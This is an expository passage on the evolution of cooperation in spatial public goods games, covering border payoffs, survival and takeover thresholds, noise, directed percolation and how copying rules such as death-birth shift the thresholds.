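At r = 4, for example, the border cooperator earns 9.4 and the defector facing it earns 5.6. A cooperator at a corner of the block earns 3.8 and a defector next to it earns 4. A lone cooperator loses 1, while its neighbours each gain 1.6 from its contributions. A lone defector earns 16, while the cooperators next to it earn 13.4 each.

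The value of 25/3 comes from the pair alone. A cooperator receives a share of r/5 from each of its five contributions, and a defecting neighbour receives the same share from two of them, because the two players have two groups in common. The cooperator is thus three shares ahead but has contributed five units, so it earns more only if 3r/5 exceeds 5, which requires r > 25/3. Only other players' contributions can lower this figure. Cooperators directly beside the pair, on either side, give both players two shares each, so their effects cancel out. The players behind each of the two, and a few further off to the sides, can put the cooperator at most eight more shares ahead. This happens at a straight border, where everyone on the cooperator's side cooperates and everyone on the defector's side defects, and the lead is 3 + 8 = 11 shares.

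No other arrangement on this lattice is better for a cooperator next to a defector, so when r is below 25/11, the defector earns more in every such pair. Under pairwise comparison, the cooperator is then more likely to copy the defector than the reverse, at any finite level of noise, and cooperators dwindle. In *Public goods games*, Hauert (2005) notes more generally that the advantage of clustering is limited, and that cooperators vanish in structured populations, just as they do in mixed ones, if r is too small.

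A lone cooperator and a lone defector break even at the same r. This is because the difference between the cooperator's and the defector's shares in a pair stays the same when every player switches strategy. A group of defectors among cooperators therefore breaks even at the same r as a group of cooperators of the same shape among defectors. In a 2×2 block of defectors surrounded by cooperators, each defector earns more than its cooperating neighbours until r reaches 25/6.

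### From payoffs to clusters and coexistence

For r between 25/11 and 25/3, how well a cooperator does depends on its surroundings. Scattered cooperators earn less than their neighbours and soon copy them, so the number of cooperators in a random starting pattern falls quickly. Cooperators survive only where enough of them happened to start together for those at the edge to earn more than the defectors outside.

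Flores and colleagues tested how large a cluster of cooperators must be to survive. They placed small clusters in a population of defectors at r = 4, with noise so low (K = 0.001) that players almost never copied a lower earner, and ran each case a thousand times. They began with one cooperator, then added its direct neighbours, then its diagonal ones. Clusters of three or fewer always died out, as the payoffs would suggest, because no cooperator in such a cluster earns more than a neighbouring defector when r is below 25/6. A fourth cooperator makes the cluster a T, and the cooperators at the ends of its arms earn more than the defectors beyond them when r is above 25/7 or 25/8, depending on the arm. Both values are below 4, and some of these clusters survived. Survival became more likely as cooperators filled the eight places around the first, but adding more beyond those made little difference.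 Wherever cooperators survived, they ended up as about 54 per cent of the population, whatever the size of the first cluster.

The starting mix can matter because cooperators need a large enough cluster to expand. The square lattice always contained some of these clusters when the population started as a random, even mix of cooperators and defectors, but when only a tenth of the players started as cooperators, such clusters were unlikely and cooperation disappeared.

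Cooperators who gain ground do not necessarily eliminate defectors, because the same payoffs also protect defectors. Inside a region of cooperators, a lone defector earns more than any of its neighbours when r is below 25/3. A neighbour copies it, and the patch of defectors grows. Once the patch has long straight edges, the cooperators along them earn more and push back. At r = 4, a 2×2 patch of defectors still grows, though only just, while a broad front of defectors retreats. Small patches of defectors expand and large ones shrink, so both strategies persist.

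*Evolutionary games on graphs* describes the same balance in Nowak and May's pairwise game with eight neighbours. For T between 8/5 and 5/3, cooperators advance along straight borders while defectors invade elsewhere, and these opposing invasions determine the share of cooperators. Schweitzer and colleagues also started from exact neighbourhood payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They found that, depending on the conditions, cooperators die out, survive as a majority in large domains, or persist only as small clusters.

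### Why a lead in payoff is not a survival threshold

The value of 25/11 applies to a straight border, and a border stops being straight as soon as one player copies another. Suppose that at r = 4 one defector on the front switches to cooperating, so that it sticks out into the defectors' half. It now earns 4.6. The defector ahead of it earns 2.4, but the defectors on its left and right earn 7.2 each because they now touch two cooperators. If the new cooperator compares itself with either of them, it will probably switch back. But the nearest cooperators on the old front earn 11, so each of those two defectors has one cooperating neighbour who earns less than it does and another who earns more.

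Whether the front moves forward or backward depends on how often each of these comparisons occurs, so no single payoff gap determines it. An advanced cooperator earns less than the defectors at its sides until r reaches 25/3, far above the 25/11 at which a straight border begins to favour cooperation. This is one reason why the survival threshold in simulations, 3.74, is well above 25/11. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) puts the takeover threshold at 5.49.

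Because of noise, the takeover threshold lies well below 25/3. Without noise (K = 0), a lone defector never copies its poorer neighbours, so below 25/3 the last defector on the lattice always spreads again and defectors cannot die out. In the same range of r, the last cooperator earns less than its neighbours and disappears. With some noise, a lone defector occasionally copies a neighbour who earns less. One such mistake removes an isolated defector, but a mistake within a large region of defectors only creates a lone cooperator, who soon switches back.

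Noise also blurs the break-even values. At r = 4, a cooperator at the corner of the 2×2 block earns 0.2 less than its defecting neighbour. When either compares payoffs with the other at K = 0.5, the cooperator copies the defector with probability 0.60 and the defector copies the cooperator with probability 0.40, so a few lucky draws can take the block past the point where it begins to grow.

The assortment condition has a different limitation. It compares the average cooperator with the average defector, but on a lattice most players never meet the other strategy. With the same straight border and r = 2, players deep inside the cooperators' half earn 5 and those deep inside the defectors' half earn 0. Cooperators earn far more on average, and since nearly all of their partners cooperate, R is close to 1 and the condition holds. But at the border the cooperator earns 2.2 and the defector 2.8.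 Players can switch strategy only there, so cooperators lose ground until none are left. The condition determines which strategy grows in a well-mixed population, where anyone may copy anyone, but it can fail when players copy only their neighbours.

Hauert and Szabó's lattice simulations show a milder form of the same gap. Wherever cooperators survived, they earned clearly more on average than defectors, yet their share of the population stayed constant. Cooperators in the middle of clusters earn a lot and raise the average, but they don't convert any defectors.

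### When only a player's own group counts

Under the single-group payoff, a player with j cooperating neighbours earns r(j + 1)/5 − 1 if it cooperates and r·j/5 if it defects. Only its four direct neighbours matter. A cooperator who has j_C cooperating neighbours leads a neighbouring defector who has j_D when

r > 5/(1 + j_C − j_D)

provided that the denominator is positive. On this lattice the cooperator in such a pair has at most three cooperating neighbours and the defector at least one, so the only possible break-even values are 5/3, 5/2 and 5. If the denominator is zero or less, the defector leads at every r.

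| Arrangement | Cooperator leads above: all-groups payoff | Cooperator leads above: single-group payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Straight border | 2.27 | 1.67 |
| Corner of a 2×2 block of cooperators | 4.17 | 2.5 |
| Cooperator one step ahead of a border, against the defector in front | 2.78 | 5 |
| The same cooperator, against a defector at its side | 8.33 | never |
| Checkerboard | 2.78 | never |
| Lone cooperator among defectors | 8.33 | never |
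| Lone defector among cooperators | 8.33 | never |

If players earn only from the group centred on them, a lone defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 4r/5. Each of those neighbours has three cooperators around it and also contributes, so it earns 4r/5 − 1. The defector is one unit ahead whatever r is, just as it would be over a cooperator in the same group. With the all-groups payoff, three of the cooperator's five contributions go to groups that the defector does not belong to, and the returns from those three outweigh the costs of contributing once r is large enough.

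Neither method is better for cooperators in every arrangement. Straight borders and compact blocks start to favour cooperators at a lower r under the single-group payoff, but irregular arrangements are much worse for them. Under that payoff, a cooperator one step ahead of the border earns less than all three defectors it touches unless r exceeds 5, whereas under the all-groups payoff it earns more than one of them from r = 2.78 upwards. Cooperators must pass through such positions to expand, so they may hold a favourable border and still fail to advance.

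Flores and colleagues' simulations agree with this. At K = 0.001 with single-group payoffs, cooperators on the square lattice died out at every r below 5, although straight borders favour them from r = 5/3. They attribute the loss to defectors' invasions outnumbering cooperators' expansions. At K = 0.1, cooperation was generally more common with the all-groups payoff than with the single-group payoff at the same r. Szabó and Hauert found that the choice of payoff changes the dynamics only slightly. That may be true for the conditions they simulated, but at very low noise on this lattice the choice can determine whether cooperators survive.

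Papers scale the all-groups payoff differently, so comparing their results requires care. Wang and Szolnoki average the payoff over a player's groups instead of summing it. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues keep the sum but divide the payoff difference by the group size in the copying formula. Neither step changes the break-even values, because it scales both players' payoffs by the same factor. But on this lattice, K = 0.5 with summed payoffs corresponds to K = 0.1 with averaged ones.

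## When cooperators survive on a lattice

As r increases, a population on a lattice passes from all defectors, through coexistence, to all cooperators. The share of cooperators rises from zero at the survival threshold to one at the takeover threshold. In a large well-mixed population, both thresholds equal the group size, so there is no range of r where the two strategies coexist. Flores and colleagues checked that fixed neighbours cause this difference by giving every player four new random group-mates at each time step. Cooperators then survived only above r = 5, the group size, and never coexisted with defectors.

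When cooperators and defectors coexist, individual players keep switching strategies while the overall share of cooperators stays roughly constant. On a finite lattice this state would eventually end, because one strategy can die out by chance and players who only copy each other cannot bring it back, but on a large lattice that takes longer than simulations run. Javarone and Battiston (2016), in *The Role of Noise in the Spatial Public Goods Game*, simulated 10,000 players for up to a million updates each, and neither strategy died out in the coexistence range.

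Interacting only with neighbours helps both cooperators and defectors survive. With the all-groups payoff and moderate noise, defectors persist up to r = 5.49, although they would disappear from a well-mixed population above r = 5.

### Published thresholds for groups of five

The survival threshold of 3.74 and the takeover threshold of 5.49 are often cited without the conditions under which they hold. The 2017 review by Perc and colleagues says only that they apply at an intermediate selection intensity. *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2010) gives the full conditions: a square lattice, the all-groups payoff, pairwise comparison and K = 0.5. *Effectiveness of conditional punishment for the evolution of public cooperation* (2013) credits 3.74 to the 2009 study by Szolnoki and colleagues, who plotted both thresholds across a range of noise levels.

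Other papers report slightly different last digits. *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2012) gives a survival threshold of 3.748, and *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* (2010) reports that defectors die out above 5.45. Such small differences are unsurprising because populations take very long to settle near a threshold.

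Changing the rules makes a much larger difference. The table below also includes two results from *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* by Takiguchi and Nemoto. These are for random networks, in which every player has four neighbours but the links follow no grid.

| Model | Earnings that count | Copying rule | Survival threshold | Takeover threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
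| Hauert and Szabó, square lattice | average over past games, reset after a switch | only higher scores, with probability proportional to the lead | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Hauert, square lattice, four group-mates drawn from eight neighbours | games with changing group-mates | only higher scores, with probability proportional to the lead | 3 | 3.65 |
| Szabó and Hauert, square lattice | single-group | pairwise comparison, K = 0.1, switching cost 0.1 | 4.526 | none given |
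| The same model, pair approximation | single-group | the same | 2.694 | none given |
| Flores and colleagues, square lattice | single-group | pairwise comparison, K = 0.001 | 5 | about 5 |
| Szolnoki and Perc, square lattice | all-groups | pairwise comparison, K = 0.5 | 3.74 | 5.49 |
| Javarone and Battiston, square lattice | all-groups | pairwise comparison, K = 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Takiguchi and Nemoto, random network | single-group | pairwise comparison, K = 0 | 2.5 | none: defectors persist |
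| Takiguchi and Nemoto, random network | single-group | pairwise comparison, very large K | 5 | 5 |

A contributor gets back r/5 of each dollar it pays in. At the survival threshold, this is 48 cents in Hauert and Szabó's model, 75 cents in Szolnoki and Perc's, and 91 cents in Szabó and Hauert's. All three use groups of five on a square lattice, so a threshold such as r = 3.74 is incomplete without the scoring and copying rules.

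### Why the thresholds differ

Hauert and Szabó's model has the lowest thresholds of the square-lattice simulations. Its players never copy a lower score, yet defectors die out above r = 3.1, where a lone defector earns more than all its neighbours. The scoring method probably explains this. A player's score averages past games, so it can lag behind the player's current position. A defector who has just shared a group with another defector still has that poor result in its average, so it may copy a cooperator even though it would earn more in its present surroundings. The lag acts as a kind of noise. Hauert and Szabó varied the neighbourhood and the option to stay out of the game but not the copying rule, so their results do not show how much each part of the rule contributes.

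Hauert's variant keeps the same group size, and players still copy a neighbour with a probability proportional to its payoff lead, but each player draws its four group-mates from eight neighbours. Both thresholds rise by more than half a unit. A cooperator at the edge of a cluster is exposed to more potential defectors, and it may not meet the same partners again.

Szabó and Hauert's threshold of 4.526 is close to the well-mixed value of 5. At that threshold, the benefit β in the equivalent pairwise game is 38 times the cost γ, while with the all-groups payoff at K = 0.5 cooperators survive once β is about 12 times γ. The difference is partly due to payoffs at the border. A cooperator who advances beyond a straight border starts to out-earn the defector in front of it at r = 5 under the single-group payoff and at r = 2.78 under the all-groups payoff.

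Szabó and Hauert also calculated the threshold without simulation, using the pair approximation. This method tracks how often two neighbours are both cooperators, both defectors or one of each, and estimates all larger patterns from those frequencies. It predicts that cooperators survive above 2.694, which is far too low for the square lattice. Szabó and Hauert attribute the gap to correlations among more than two players. Pair frequencies contain little information about a cluster's shape, which determines which players earn more at its border.

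The survival threshold also depends on the scale of the payoffs. In *Cooperation and competition between pair and multi-player social games in spatial populations*, multiplying all public goods payoffs by 0.266 raises the threshold from 3.74 to 4.33. At K = 0.5, this is equivalent to leaving the payoffs unchanged and raising the noise K to about 1.9. The value 3.74 therefore depends on both the noise and the convention that each contribution equals 1.

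### Wandering colonies and directed percolation

Just above the survival threshold, cooperators live in small colonies surrounded by defectors. Szabó and Hauert describe how these colonies move at random, merge when they meet, and sometimes divide. A colony can also shrink until it disappears. Cooperators persist if colonies divide often enough to replace those that vanish, and die out otherwise.

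Physicists call this kind of transition directed percolation, after water seeping down through porous rock, where each wet pore may or may not pass water to the pores below it. If too few pores connect, the water stops at some depth, but above a critical proportion it can keep going indefinitely. In the game, time takes the place of depth and cooperators take the place of wet pores. A player can become a cooperator only by copying a neighbouring cooperator, just as a pore gets its water only from a pore above. Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011), in *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment*, compare copying to the spread of an infection, which also needs a carrier and cannot return once the last carrier has recovered.

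The analogy yields a numerical prediction. Near the threshold, the share of cooperators follows a power law:

share of cooperators ∝ (r − survival threshold)^b

Szabó and Hauert measured the exponent b as 0.55 ± 0.03, and Hauert gives 0.58 as the value for directed percolation in two dimensions. In a theory that ignores spatial structure, the share of cooperators would fall in a straight line, with b = 1. If r drops from 0.1 above the threshold to 0.001 above it, the share falls to 1 per cent of its original value when b = 1, but only to about 8 per cent when b = 0.55. Cooperators therefore remain fairly common until r is very close to the threshold, and then their numbers collapse.

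Systems that share such exponents belong to the same universality class, even if they have little else in common. According to *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas* (Villegas and Meloni, 2026), a system should fall into the directed percolation class if it has one fluctuating quantity, short-range interactions, a single stable state that it cannot leave, and no special symmetry or conservation law. The lattice game has two states that it cannot leave, all defectors and all cooperators, but near the survival threshold only the first is stable, because a single defector placed among cooperators would spread.

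Villegas and Meloni tested the claim on a triangular lattice with two games, one played in pairs and the other in groups of three, with three-player payoffs that no set of pairwise games can reproduce. They set the payoffs at the critical point, placed one cooperator among defectors, and recorded how long its descendants lasted. They repeated this tens of millions of times for the three-player game and hundreds of millions of times for the pairwise one. The chance that any descendants remained fell with time as a power law, with an exponent of 0.44 in the pairwise game and 0.45 in the three-player game, compared with 0.4505 for directed percolation. With these exponents, the chance of survival falls to about 35 per cent of its previous value each time the elapsed time increases tenfold.

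Villegas and Meloni varied what a cooperator earns when it faces only defectors, and found a critical value of 0.038 in the pairwise game and 0.262 in the three-player game. The critical payoff depends on the rules of the game, even though cooperators die out in the same way across many games. An exponent measured in one model therefore cannot be used to predict the r at which cooperators survive in another.

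Their test also shows that genuine group payoffs need not change the universality class, although the three-player game is not a public goods game. Szabó and Hauert's measurement could not show this because it used the single-group payoff, which makes the game effectively pairwise. In 2011 Szolnoki and colleagues wrote that researchers had confirmed directed percolation only for the spatial Prisoner's Dilemma, and they verified the power law in just a few cases because of the computing time it requires.

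Simulations near the threshold are demanding because fluctuations in the number of cooperators grow as r approaches it, and so does the distance over which players' strategies are correlated. A small lattice may lose its last colonies of cooperators by chance at a value of r where a large one would keep them. Szabó and Hauert used lattices of up to 2,000 players on each side, and Szolnoki and colleagues used up to 5,000 on each side, or 25 million players, with runs of up to ten million steps. Hauert draws the lesson for conservation biology that, for a species near extinction, there may be no typical patch size or time span that would let an observer understand the whole from a part.

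At the takeover threshold the roles are reversed, and small, thread-like clusters of defectors wander among cooperators, divide and vanish. Hauert expects this transition to belong to the same class, though the share of defectors seems to fall linearly in his simulations. He suspects that the power law appears only very close to the threshold, where the system takes extremely long to settle.

### How noise shifts the thresholds

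Szolnoki and colleagues (2009) found that when players copy the wrong neighbour more often, the effect on cooperators depends on whether players meet in pairs or in larger groups. They simulated lattices with 400 to 1,600 players along each side and traced both thresholds as K varied.

In the pairwise version, each player shares a separate two-person pool with each of its four neighbours on the square lattice. Cooperators do best at intermediate noise K, where they survive at lower returns than at either extreme. When K is close to zero or very large, they survive only if a player gets back at least as much from its own contribution as it put in, as in a well-mixed population. With groups of five and the all-groups payoff, the survival threshold instead falls steadily as noise decreases, so cooperators do best with almost no noise.

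Szolnoki and colleagues attribute the difference to triangles, sets of three players who are all neighbours of one another. The square lattice has none. In pairwise games, cooperators need noise to survive on lattices without triangles, but they can survive without it on lattices whose triangles overlap. Playing in groups of five has much the same effect as adding triangles, because two neighbours of the same player affect each other's payoffs even though no link joins them. Results on other networks support this explanation. The honeycomb lattice and random networks with four neighbours per player also have few or no triangles, and switching from pairs to groups changed the pattern there in the same way. The triangular lattice already has overlapping triangles, and low noise was best for cooperators there in both pairs and groups of seven.

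The border payoffs suggest how some noise can help cooperators in the pairwise case. Suppose that players count a single group, r is 4.5, and a cooperator has advanced one step beyond a straight border. It earns 0.8, and the defector in front of it earns 0.9. At K = 0.001 that defector practically never copies the cooperator. At K = 0.1 it does so in 27 per cent of comparisons, so a line of cooperators can sometimes advance where strict comparison would always drive it back. With still more noise, payoffs affect copying so little that clustering no longer helps cooperators. The single-group results in the table fit this account, with a survival threshold of 5 at K = 0.001 and 4.526 at K = 0.1. With the all-groups payoff, the advanced cooperator already earns more than the defector in front of it at these values of r, so noise only hinders its advance.

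On the square lattice, the range in which cooperators and defectors coexist in the pairwise Prisoner's Dilemma shrinks to nothing as the noise K approaches zero. In the public goods game, this range keeps a nonzero width in the same limit on every network studied by 2011. Szolnoki and colleagues therefore regard K = 0.5 as typical of low noise in the group game. Populations also settle faster at this value than at smaller ones.

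Javarone and Battiston explored much higher noise with the all-groups payoff. The coexistence range narrowed as K increased, until both thresholds met at r = 5 when K was about 10. From that K upward, the lattice gave roughly the same result as a well-mixed population. At still higher noise, a run close to r = 5 could end with either all cooperators or all defectors. When K is so large that payoffs no longer matter, the average share of cooperators stays constant over time, so their chance of taking over equals their initial share.

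In a second experiment, Javarone and Battiston mixed two kinds of player. Some copied with K = 0.5, while the rest copied the chosen neighbour with probability one half, whatever the payoffs. Cooperators and defectors still coexisted when only about 3 per cent of players took payoffs into account, so neighbourhoods can evidently sustain cooperation even if most players copy at random.

Guan, Wu and Wang (2007), in *Effects of inhomogeneous activity of players and noise on cooperation*, found that the share of cooperators could rise with noise, fall with it, or pass through a maximum or minimum, depending on r and on whether all players updated at once. Some of this variety arises because the two thresholds move towards 5 from opposite sides as K rises. Raising K from 0.5 to 10 eliminates the cooperators at r = 4 and the defectors at r = 5.2.

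### Random networks and the two extremes of noise

Takiguchi and Nemoto studied the extremes of noise with equations. They sorted players by strategy and by number of cooperating neighbours, which gives ten types when everyone has four neighbours. An approximate master equation for each type describes how that type's share changes when players or their neighbours switch strategy. The method keeps more information than the pair approximation but still ignores closed loops of neighbours, so it suits random networks, which have few short loops, better than it suits lattices. They compared the equations with simulations of 100,000 players, using the single-group payoff.

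Without noise (K = 0), only who earns more matters, and with the single-group payoff this can change only at the break-even values r = 5/3, 5/2 and 5. The share of cooperators is therefore constant between these values. It jumps from zero at r = 5/2 and jumps again at r = 5. Cooperators thus disappear abruptly when K is exactly zero, rather than gradually as is typical of directed percolation.

Above 2.5, a cooperator earns more than a neighbouring defector if it has just one more cooperating neighbour. On the square lattice at K = 0.001, however, cooperators survive only above 5. Loops probably account for much of the difference from random networks. In a network without short loops, a defector next to a cluster of cooperators usually touches only one of them, so any member with two cooperating neighbours earns more than the defector. On the square lattice, defectors beside a bump in the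 border touch two cooperators and earn twice as much as they would from one. The pair approximation also ignores loops, which would explain why its threshold of 2.694, though intended for the lattice, is much closer to the one on random networks.

The behaviour at very low noise remains unsettled. In Takiguchi and Nemoto's simulations, the boundary of the coexistence range changes sharply at low K around r = 4. Their equations do not reproduce this change, and they attribute the discrepancy to the finite size of the simulated network and the limited accuracy of the method. Their result also seems to conflict with the 2009 study, which found that pairwise games on random networks with four neighbours favoured cooperators most at some positive level of noise. The two findings should agree because the single-group game is a pairwise game. The value of 2.5 applies at exactly K = 0, so it may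 be a poor guide to games in which players make even rare mistakes.

In the equations and simulations without noise, defectors survive in tiny numbers when r is above 5. A lone defector always earns one unit more than its cooperating neighbours, so sooner or later one of them copies it. The two adjacent defectors then have only three cooperating neighbours each and earn 3r/5. The cooperators around them earn 4r/5 − 1, which is more when r exceeds 5. One of the two defectors soon copies a cooperator, leaving a single defector on either the original site or the one next to it. Takiguchi and Nemoto compare the movement to that of an inchworm.

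When two such wanderers meet, they merge and shrink back to one, so their number falls in inverse proportion to time. On a finite network this continues until one defector remains, and without noise it never disappears. On an infinite network some wanderers never meet. With noise, a lone defector occasionally copies a poorer neighbour, so defectors can die out. The same reasoning applies to the square lattice with single-group payoffs, so at K = 0.001 the takeover threshold of about 5 in the table marks the point at which defectors dwindle to a few isolated wanderers.

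Under the all-groups payoff, wandering defectors appear without noise (K = 0) when r lies between 25/4 and 25/3. Takiguchi and Nemoto point out that the 2009 study classified this range as one where only cooperators remain. They are right that, strictly defined, the range doesn't belong in that class, because nothing can remove the last defector without noise. In practice, though, the defectors are a vanishing fraction of players.

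When K is very large, copying is close to a coin toss, and Takiguchi and Nemoto treat payoffs as a small correction to it. Random copying still produces clusters, since neighbours copy one another, but it leaves the average share of cooperators unchanged. It also gives a cooperator and a defector who are neighbours exactly the same number of cooperating neighbours on average, so defectors at the edge of a cluster gain as much from it as the cooperators they compete with. Their payoffs then differ only by the cooperator's net cost, c − r·c/5, which becomes a gain only when r exceeds 5. Takiguchi and Nemoto find the same threshold for the all-groups payoff, so under pairwise comparison with very large K, cooperators get no help from their neighbours with either way of counting payoffs.

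## How the copying rule decides whether neighbourhoods help

On a large square lattice with groups of five and very weak selection, pairwise comparison favours cooperators only when r exceeds 5, as in a well-mixed population. Under the death-birth rule, a copy of a neighbour replaces a randomly chosen player, and neighbours who earn more are more likely to be copied. With the same lattice, groups and payoffs, this rule favours cooperators from r = 3.57 upwards.

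The gap arises because a cooperator's contributions also raise the payoffs of rivals whose strategies may replace its own. The copying rule determines which beneficiaries of a contribution also compete with the contributor.

### When those who benefit are also rivals

Biologists encountered this problem before anyone studied public goods games on lattices. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton called a population viscous if its organisms stay near their birthplace. Neighbours in a viscous population tend to be relatives, so helping them often helps carriers of the same gene. But relatives who stay together also compete for the same space, so extra offspring for one can mean fewer for another. In 1992 Wilson, Pollock and Dugatkin simulated such a population on a grid and found that the two effects seemed to cancel exactly.

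Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, showed why with a short calculation. His population lives on many patches, each with n breeding females. A female who helps gives up c offspring, and her help adds r·c offspring to the patch, spread equally over all n females including herself. This is a public goods game with payoffs counted in offspring. The females then die. Each of their offspring stays on its patch with probability s and otherwise moves to a distant one, and the offspring on each patch compete for its n places.

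In the simplest version, offspring are copies of their mothers. Let Q be a female's relatedness to a random offspring born on her patch, her own included. Her help has three effects on the number of copies of her genes:

- She loses c offspring with relatedness 1.
- The patch gains r·c offspring with average relatedness Q.
- The patch now has (r − 1)c extra offspring. A fraction s of them stay and displace competitors, and a fraction s of those competitors were also born there and have relatedness Q.

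Helping spreads if the sum is positive:

−c + r·c·Q − s²(r − 1)c·Q > 0

or, after rearranging,

r·Q(1 − s²) > 1 − s²Q

Q depends on s as well. Two random offspring from one patch have the same mother with probability 1/n. If their mothers differ, the offspring are related only if both mothers were themselves born on the patch, which has probability s²:

Q = 1/n + (n − 1)s²Q/n

This equation rearranges to 1 − s²Q = n·Q(1 − s²). Putting that into the condition for helping to spread cancels both Q and s, and leaves

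r > n

For example, when n = 5 and s = 0.9, Q is 0.57. If extra offspring displaced nobody nearby, helping would spread at any r above 1/Q, or 1.76, as the assortment condition also gives. Local competition raises the threshold to 5. Staying at home more often increases both relatedness and competition, and the threshold stays at 5.

Taylor also found that the timing of the help matters. If five females have ten offspring each, and the offspring play the game among themselves just before they disperse, the group has 50 members, but helping spreads when r exceeds 5. The extra offspring leave before they compete, so much of the benefit goes elsewhere.

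### Who competes with whom

Lattice models have no separate dispersal stage, so the copying rule alone determines how far away a player's competitors are. Besides pairwise comparison and death-birth, two other rules are common. Under birth-death, the program picks a player from the whole population, with higher earners more likely to be picked, and a copy of that player replaces a random neighbour. Under imitation, a random player keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, and is more likely to choose the strategy of a higher earner.

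Theorists usually say that selection favours cooperation if a single cooperator among defectors has more than a 1/Z chance of taking over a population of Z players. On a lattice, the chance would be exactly 1/Z if payoffs had no effect, because every player would be equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole population.

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, applied this test to the pairwise game with benefit β and cost γ. For weak selection on large networks with k neighbours per player, they found that death-birth favours cooperation when

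β/γ > k

Under imitation, the ratio must exceed k + 2. Birth-death never favours cooperation as long as both β and γ are positive.

They obtained these rules by pair approximation, which is not exact. Chen (2013), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, proved the rules for death-birth and imitation on large networks where all players have the same number of neighbours. The proof covers any starting number of cooperators. In a finite population under death-birth, his condition becomes

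β/γ > (Z − 2)/(Z/k − 2)

With four neighbours and 100 players, the benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed 4.26, compared with 4 in a very large population. If the population size Z is at most 2k, where k is the number of neighbours, death-birth updating cannot favour cooperation at any ratio.

Under death-birth, the competitors for a vacant site are all neighbours of that site, so they are two steps from one another. In the pairwise game, a cooperator helps players one step away, who on the four-neighbour lattice are not its competitors for the site. Under birth-death, a cooperator that helps a neighbour makes that neighbour more likely to reproduce and replace the cooperator. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) concludes that competition among neighbouring cooperators exactly cancels the benefit of clustering under this rule. The result holds even when players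 divide their time unequally among their neighbours, provided that everyone spends the same total time interacting.

Much depends on whether a death comes before or after a birth. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013) call this troubling, because natural populations do not alternate strictly between single births and single deaths. In *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, they propose a rule that mixes the two processes.

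Grafen and Archetti (2008), in *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations*, argue that the order of events matters biologically only by changing how far from the helper the competition falls. In a population of constant size, every additional offspring takes a place from someone else. They group those who might lose their places into "circles of compensation" according to how many dispersal steps separate them from the player who received the help.

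Every such population has a balancing distance. If competition falls at that distance, clustering slows selection without changing its direction. If competition falls farther away, selection favours helping neighbours, and if it falls closer, selection favours harming them. When players die one at a time, the balancing distance is one step. Birth-death competition also falls at one step, while death-birth competition falls at two. In Taylor's model the whole generation dies at once, so the balancing distance is two steps, and competition among dispersed offspring also falls at two steps. Overlapping generations therefore make help with reproduction easier to evolve, because they shorten the balancing distance without changing where competition falls.

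### The thresholds from random walks

In the public goods game with the all-groups payoff, a cooperator's contributions also reach players two steps away. Wang and Szolnoki calculate the consequences with random walks, in which each step goes to a random neighbour. They start from the voter model, where players copy neighbours regardless of payoff. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (2026) explains that evolutionary games on networks extend this model by letting payoffs influence the copying. When selection is weak, this influence is too small to change the arrangement of strategies that random copying produces. The calculation below is for a large lattice where every site has the same surroundings.

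The copying rule determines whose payoff a cooperator must exceed for its strategy to spread. Let π(0) be a cooperator's expected payoff, and let π(1) and π(2) be the expected payoffs of players one and two random steps away from it. Under pairwise comparison, a cooperator and its neighbour consider copying each other equally often, so the cooperator's strategy spreads if π(0) > π(1). Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024) find in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* that a strategy's growth rate under this rule is proportional to π(0) − π(1) in any group game on a regular network without triangles, however many strategies there are. Under death-birth, the strategy spreads if π(0) > π(2), because the competitors for a vacant site are two steps apart. The average π(2) includes the cooperator's own payoff, because the cooperator is one of those competitors and a two-step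 walk can return to its start.

**What those players earn.** Let S(m) be the chance that a player m random steps away from a cooperator also cooperates, so that S(0) = 1. With the all-groups payoff,

π(m) = (r·c/n)[S(m) + 2k·S(m + 1) + k²·S(m + 2)] − n·c·S(m)

The bracket sums the contributions the player shares in. Of the n² walks across the player's n groups, one stays with the player, 2k end after one step and k² end after two steps. The last term is the cost of contributing to n groups.

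**How similarity falls with distance.** Under random copying, a player has taken its strategy from one of its neighbours. A cooperator is therefore as likely to match another player as it is to match a random neighbour of that player. The exception is when the "other" player is the cooperator itself, because the match is then certain, whereas a neighbour matches only with probability S(1). Taking one more step thus lowers the chance of a match only if the walk has just returned to its start. Write d for 1 − S(1). A walk is at its start with probability 1 after no steps, 0 after one, 1/k after two and p after three, so

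S(0) − S(1) = d

S(1) − S(2) = 0

S(2) − S(3) = d/k

S(3) − S(4) = p·d

**The comparison.** Under pairwise comparison, the first three of these differences enter the payoff gap:

π(0) − π(1) = (r·c/n)(1 + k)d − n·c·d = c·d(r − n)

The gap is positive only if r exceeds n. Cooperators cluster on the lattice, as the positive d/k shows, but the gain from clustering only offsets the cost of contributing to k additional groups.

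Under death-birth, the differences span two steps. S(0) − S(2) is d, S(1) − S(3) is d/k, and S(2) − S(4) is d/k + p·d. This gives

π(0) − π(2) = (r·c/n)(1 + 2 + k + k²p)d − n·c·d

which is positive if

r > n²/(k + 3 + k²p)

On the square lattice with four neighbours, a walk cannot return to its start in three steps, so the return probability p is 0 and the threshold is 25/7, or 3.57. With eight neighbours, 24 of the 512 three-step walks return, so p = 3/64 and the threshold is 81/14, or 5.79. *Public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2024) reports the same value for eight neighbours and extends the method to irregular networks.

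Li, Wu and Wang (2013), in *Cooperation with both synergistic and local interactions*, had reached the death-birth threshold by another route. Their pair approximation, which ignores triangles, gives

r > n²/(n + 2)

This is the random-walk formula with p = 0, since k + 3 equals n + 2. On a ring where each player has two neighbours, it gives 9/5, which matches an earlier exact calculation. In simulations of 400 players on random networks, with a million runs to estimate each takeover probability, the formula predicted well where that probability crossed 1/400. But on the eight-neighbour lattice, the formula gives 7.36 instead of 5.79.

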